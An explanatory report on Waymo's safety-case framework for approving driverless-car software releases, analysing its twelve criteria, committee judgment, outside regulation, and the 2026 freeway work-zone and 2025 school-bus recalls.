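For example, the claim that a car stays out of closed freeway lanes might depend on three other claims: that the company's maps include planned closures, that perception software detects the cones and signs at unplanned ones, and that planning software won't steer the car into a closure to get around a slow truck. Reviewers then look for defeaters, ways the claim could be false even though the evidence is accurate. A road crew might start work two hours early, or space its cones so widely that a gap looks like an open lane.

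Waymo uses a set of methods and committees, called its Safety Framework, to approve each release. In its safety case, the company explains the framework and tests whether it is sound. Favarò and colleagues write in their 2025 paper that the case should show that consistent use of the framework will keep the system acceptably safe from one release to the next. Waymo then doesn't have to write a new argument for every update, but a weakness in the framework can affect every release approved under it.

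### Waymo's twelve criteria

The table groups the criteria by what they examine.

| Subject | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Design and engineering work | System safety; cybersecurity; verification and validation |
| Driving | Collision avoidance testing; predicted collision risk; impeded progress; road-rule compliance; interactions with pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users; high-severity assessment |
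| Known problems | Conservative severity estimates; risk management |
| The working fleet | Field safety |

The engineering criteria partly measure how thoroughly people have done their work. For system safety, engineers list the possible causes of each hazard, including malfunctions, insufficiencies and foreseeable misuse, and rate them by probability and worst plausible harm. Verification checks the release against written requirements.

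Staff rate each software bug by the worst harm it could plausibly cause, even if it has caused none. Risk management addresses behavior that the requirements missed or covered poorly. Any risk still above "very low" after engineers have reduced it becomes an escalated issue with a resolution deadline.

One of the driving criteria, collision avoidance testing, compares the release with a reference driver such as NIEON. The other criteria cover the car's driving more broadly.

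#### Predicted collision risk

Waymo predicts how many collisions per million miles a release will have at each level of severity, and compares this rate with a human benchmark. The data include real collisions, near collisions and simulated outcomes, from testing and past service. Reviewers consider how confident they are in the difference from the benchmark, whether the release is worse than earlier ones, and how it handles particular kinds of interaction.

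Much of the data comes from earlier software releases because a new release has done so little driving. Waymo uses this data where the older software is still "behaviorally relevant," which is a judgment about how much an update has changed. Engineers can also learn little from this criterion about a car that drives through an empty work zone, unless they simulate the same drive with workers present.

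#### High-severity situations

For the high-severity assessment, Waymo lists foreseeable situations that could cause serious injury, including those the car initiates and those it responds to. It checks how many of these situations its tests cover, how the car performs in them, and how often new ones appear.

The rate of new discoveries can help estimate how often unseen types of conflict will occur. Suppose engineers have collected 1,000 dangerous conflicts, and 12 of them are the only example of their type. By the Good-Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, the chance that the next conflict will be of an unseen type is about 12 in 1,000, or 1.2 percent. This works only if the next conflict comes from the same kind of driving and is found by the same search methods. A company that has driven mostly on city streets can't use it to estimate what its vehicles will encounter on freeways.

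#### Road rules and obstruction

To assess whether its cars follow road rules, Waymo translates traffic laws into testable requirements and sets minimum scores for groups of scenarios. It also estimates how often the cars break the most important rules, either per mile or per encounter.

Whether violations are counted per mile or per encounter matters for rare situations. If a car meets a stopped school bus once every 20,000 miles and illegally passes one bus in 20, it commits one violation every 400,000 miles. That per-mile rate can make the problem look small even though the car fails in 5 percent of its encounters with stopped school buses.

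The impeded-progress criterion measures the opposite kind of mistake, such as stopping improperly, driving too slowly or becoming stranded. A change that improves the score on one criterion can worsen the score on the other. The defect behind Waymo's 2025 school-bus recall came from a feature meant to keep cars out of the way.

#### Field safety

Once a release is in service, Waymo monitors it for risks that nobody had identified or accepted, and can suspend some or all of the service in response. This field safety monitoring can catch hazards that the other criteria missed, but only after the cars have exposed the public to them.

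### Combining the evidence by judgment

Favarò and colleagues say that nobody can yet combine the risks from such different sources into a single figure. Waymo's leaders therefore weigh the results together. No criterion automatically outranks the others, and one poor indicator seldom decides the outcome, although single events have blocked releases and restricted service.

The owner of each method reports on the release. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. The board also approves the targets before each evaluation, which makes it harder to lower a target after seeing the results.

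The 2025 paper doesn't include those targets. It explains that industry and regulators should agree on minimum benchmarks, and must first agree on what to measure. That is a good reason not to propose a legal minimum yet, but Waymo could publish its own targets without asking anyone else to adopt them. Waymo has done this for some methods, including the comparison with NIEON.

A committee's judgment has advantages over a formula. A release might do well on every average measure and still have driven toward a police officer once in testing, and a committee can stop to find out why. With a single score, engineers would also have an incentive to raise it in ways that don't make the car safer. A committee that is unsure about one ability, such as driving in dense fog, can approve the release without that ability.

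However, the twelve criteria are not all independent. Suppose two methods each miss 10 percent of hazards. If their misses are unrelated, only 1 percent of hazards are missed by both. If both methods use the same perception data, and errors in that data cause all the misses, 10 percent are missed by both, and adding a third method that uses the same data won't help. If perception software fails to detect a row of cones, for example, the cones could be missing from the log search, the simulation built from the log, and the collision estimate.

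Outsiders also can't easily check a judgment. If they learn only that the board approved a release, they can't tell whether it weighed a poor result against better ones or overlooked it. Waymo could keep relying on judgment and still publish its targets, the results and its reasons for any exceptions.

The most basic objection is that the developer is judging itself. Waymo has a separate team write the safety case and another internal reviewer check it for bias. These checks offer some protection against engineers being too attached to their own methods. But everyone involved works for a company that benefits from launching, so internal review can't replace outside review.

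### Outside standards and assessments

Outsiders can run black-box tests, like the two from Michigan, without access to the software. This avoids the conflict of interest and could help people compare companies. But these tests can detect problems only in the situations they include. None of the 14 tasks in the Michigan driving exam involves a closed lane, so a car that regularly enters work zones could pass all of them. Developers can also train for a published exam. A black-box test is therefore more useful as a minimum requirement than as a full safety assessment.

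A quantitative risk budget sets the highest acceptable rate of each kind of harm and divides it among hazards. If the limit were two serious-injury crashes per 100 million miles, a company might allot 5 percent of that to work zones, or one crash per billion miles. The company must then state how much risk it accepts from each source. But confirming the work-zone figure by driving would take 3 billion miles without such a crash, or more than 14 years at 4 million miles a week. Engineers would instead have to multiply estimates of how often cars meet closures, how often they enter them and how often an entry injures someone. The last estimate is especially uncertain, so the budget also depends on judgment.

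Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that a lower average crash rate isn't enough to make a self-driving car acceptably safe. His criteria also require that the car not drive negligently or shift risk onto vulnerable people such as pedestrians, and that its maker follow safety standards and correct recurring dangerous behavior. Under these criteria, a fleet with very few crashes would still be unacceptable if it kept driving into work zones. People judge human drivers similarly, since a good record doesn't excuse running a red light. The criteria are harder to apply when they conflict, for example if a measure that protects pedestrians slightly increases the risk to passengers.

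The United Nations has developed a multi-pillar assessment method that combines a catalogue of scenarios, simulation, track tests, tests on real roads, an audit of the company's safety management, and monitoring after deployment. Unlike Waymo's process, it gives an outside authority a role in judging the evidence. It still relies heavily on the developer's material, because no authority could repeat all of the simulations.

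The method itself is guidance, but in January 2026 a UN working party approved a draft regulation that builds on it. The working party's parent body is due to vote on the draft in June. New UN regulations take effect six months after the UN notifies member countries, so even if this one passes in June, it could not become binding before about the end of the year, and then only in countries that apply it. The European Union has had its own rules since 2022, with a similar mix of audits, tests and monitoring.

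US federal law doesn't require a company to get approval before putting a vehicle that meets existing standards on the road. NHTSA mainly acts afterwards, through investigations and recalls. States can add their own requirements. California issues permits for testing and operating driverless cars, and it can restrict those permits.

### Limiting the risk after approval

Approval also covers how a company will deploy the release. Favarò and colleagues write that a company can limit the remaining risk by excluding difficult conditions from the operational design domain, introducing the release to a few cars at a time, capping the fleet's mileage and allowing fewer miles in cities where it is less certain of the car's performance.

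A mileage cap limits the expected harm even when nobody knows the true rate:

expected harm ≤ highest plausible rate × mileage cap

Suppose a software release has driven 3 million test miles without an injury crash. By the rule of three, the 95 percent upper bound on its injury crash rate is one per million miles. If the true rate is within that bound, a company that caps the release at 200,000 driverless miles should expect at most 0.2 injury crashes, and the chance of having any is at most 18 percent. Without a cap, a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week should expect up to four in the first week.

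The bound holds only if testing resembled the driving that follows. Another 200,000 miles without an injury crash would lower the upper bound only from 1 to 0.94 injury crashes per million miles, so before raising the cap, the company should look at more common problems, such as traffic violations and unexpected braking.

Monitoring determines how long a hazard can go undetected. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week covers more than half a million miles a day, so even a short delay in detection adds a lot of exposure. If monitoring reveals a serious problem, the company can suspend service in the affected conditions while it looks for the cause.

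A recall is a formal process for correcting a safety defect, and it doesn't always require cars to go back to a workshop. Waymo owns its cars and can update their software remotely. It can also restrict them before it has a permanent remedy. When Waymo recalled cars in May 2026 because they could drive onto flooded roads, NHTSA recorded tighter weather limits and updated maps as an interim remedy. Every affected car already had that update by the time of the recall.

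### The freeway closures of 2026

Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025, according to *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban* (Sataua, 2026). The following spring, its cars started driving into work zones.

#### April to July

According to Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), one of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into a planned freeway work zone on April 11, and five did so on April 19. The company's Field Safety Committee began meeting the next day. The committee restricted freeway driving until Waymo had made operational changes to improve how it recognized and responded to closures.

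On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into active construction lanes. According to the filing, the software failed to recognize the work zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving again on May 19. In a statement quoted by SFist (2026), the company said it was working "to integrate recent technical learnings into our software" and expected to return soon.

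The Safety Board asked for more information on June 1 and decided on a recall a week later. Waymo reported the recall to the government on June 12, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), and began updating the 3,871 affected cars on June 16. The new software was meant to recognize work zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and made remote staff better able to help a car that had entered one.

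The filing says that freeway operations began to resume on June 25, before the last cars received the update on June 29. Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, reported the cars' return on July 29, and Sataua also dates a gradual return to late July. The June date may refer to driving without public passengers.

#### October and November

The entries started again in the fall. Waymo's next filing lists eight between October 1 and November 6, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo updated its software on November 6 to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, but the filing lists three more entries on November 9.

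The sources give different dates for what may be the same incident. Sataua reports that three cars entered an active closure on US 101 near Burlingame on November 5. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), published on November 17, places this in the previous week, which fits the filing's date of November 9 better. There may have been two incidents, or one incident that was misdated. Either way, the filing shows that cars entered closed lanes after the November 6 update.

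The day after three cars entered a work zone, another Waymo car tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break, a moving roadblock that slows the traffic behind it. Rivers reports that the car drove briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked its way. A traffic break needs no cones or closure signs, so detecting them better might not have prevented the incident.

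On November 11, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the order covers both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless-testing permit. The department called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" and said the cars had repeatedly entered zones with workers and equipment. It told KQED that the restriction would last until Waymo demonstrated effective corrective action.

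Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips nationwide. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). The company continued to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

On November 19, Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned intersections where police or emergency workers direct traffic. The second recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer who was then temporarily hidden from view. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo finished updating the cars for the intersection problem on November 6 but was still working on a remedy for closed lanes. At the end of November, the cars were still off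 the freeways.

#### Was the restriction justified?

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the 11 fall entries, which is reassuring but weak evidence. Even if each entry had a 24 percent chance of causing a collision, all 11 would end without one about 5 percent of the time. A collision at freeway speed with someone working on foot would probably be fatal.

Waymo had also tried to correct the problem three times, with operational changes after the April entries, new software in June and an update on November 6. Cars entered closed lanes after each attempt. The restriction was proportionate because Waymo had not shown it could control the hazard, and the rest of the service kept running. It may make some trips less safe, since passengers who need a freeway may take a human-driven car instead, but Waymo's published crash comparison covers only surface streets and can't be used to estimate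 the size of that effect.

### Finding the hazard and confirming a fix

This hazard might not have appeared in most of the usual evidence, because entering the work zones caused no crashes and there is nobody in an empty work zone for a car to have a conflict or near miss with.

The Phoenix closures were planned, so engineers could have compared a list of closures with the routes their cars had driven. This would have shown when a car entered a closure, even if it had detected no cones. For unplanned closures, they could search for cars traveling in a lane that all other traffic had left.

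Tests with staged road closures would help reveal software that fails often, but 50 tests would have only a 5 percent chance of catching software that enters one closure in 1,000. To estimate the failure rate from road driving, Waymo would need to count both the closures its cars entered and those they handled correctly. The accounts of its filings give only the number entered.

A few days without an entry are weak evidence that an update worked. There were eight entries in the 37 days to November 6, or about one every four and a half days. If the update had done nothing, and entries occurred independently, Waymo would have had a 52 percent chance of seeing none in the next three days. That chance would fall to 5 percent after two weeks, but it would take longer if entries tend to come in groups, as they did in April and May. Two weeks without an entry would show that the rate had probably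 fallen, but not whether it was acceptable.

Counting encounters with closures gives a more useful target. To show with 95 percent confidence that its cars enter fewer than one closure in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters without an entry. The encounters should involve different closures, because ten cars passing the same well-marked work zone provide little more evidence than one.

Waymo can collect some of this evidence with specialists behind the wheel, although whenever a specialist took over, it would have to simulate what the car would have done otherwise. It should include moving closures, such as traffic breaks, among the kinds of closure it holds back for testing.

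The remedy could also create a new hazard. Software that slows whenever it might be in a work zone may brake for a few stray cones on an open freeway, where a sudden drop in speed can cause a rear-end collision. Waymo therefore needs to measure false alarms as well as missed closures. The DMV and Waymo should agree on the required results before the tests begin, so that "effective corrective action" isn't defined afterward to fit the results.

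### The school-bus recall

Waymo had earlier had trouble confirming a fix for how its cars responded to school buses. In the fall of 2025, its cars would stop or start to stop for a bus with flashing red lights, then drive on before the bus had finished loading or unloading. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), another filing by Waymo, traces this to a feature that kept cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. The software could wrongly classify the car as being in the way and needing to move.

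The feature had existed for some time without causing this behavior. The problem appeared only with the August 20, 2025 release, which changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Miles driven with earlier releases were therefore falsely reassuring about the new one, even though the feature itself had not changed.

| | School buses | Freeway closures, first recall |
|---|---|---|
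| First event in the filing | September 22, 2025 | April 11, 2026 |
| Remedy installed in all cars | November 17, 2025 | June 29, 2026 |
| Decision to recall | December 2, 2025 | June 8, 2026 |
| After the remedy | Most of the violations that prompted NHTSA's later inquiry | 11 more entries in October and November |

Field monitoring worked fairly well at first. It identified the September 22 event, which led to no citation, and a rising rate of similar events prompted an analysis in October. On October 30, the Field Safety Committee decided to send a correction without waiting for the next regular release. The cars received it between November 5 and 17. Waymo decided on a recall after all the cars had been updated, whereas its June recall for freeway closures came before the remedy.

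Outside records were also important, because a school district has information about violations that a company's detectors might miss. Waymo's filing lists 12 citations between September 25 and November 14. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* describes a November letter from the Austin school district that listed 19 incidents. The totals aren't directly comparable, because an incident doesn't always lead to a citation.

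Claims Journal reports that in November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction had failed. The later violations don't necessarily mean that the original error remained, because the 2025 filing describes one cause, and cars could still pass buses for other reasons, such as failing to detect the flashing lights.

Testing only for the original error could therefore make the correction look complete while cars continued to pass stopped school buses. A more useful measure is the share of stopped school buses that the cars handle correctly, whatever the cause of each failure. Waymo's Safety Board also considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. That comparison gives context for the risk, but judging whether the correction worked requires comparing the cars' own failure rate per bus before and after the update.
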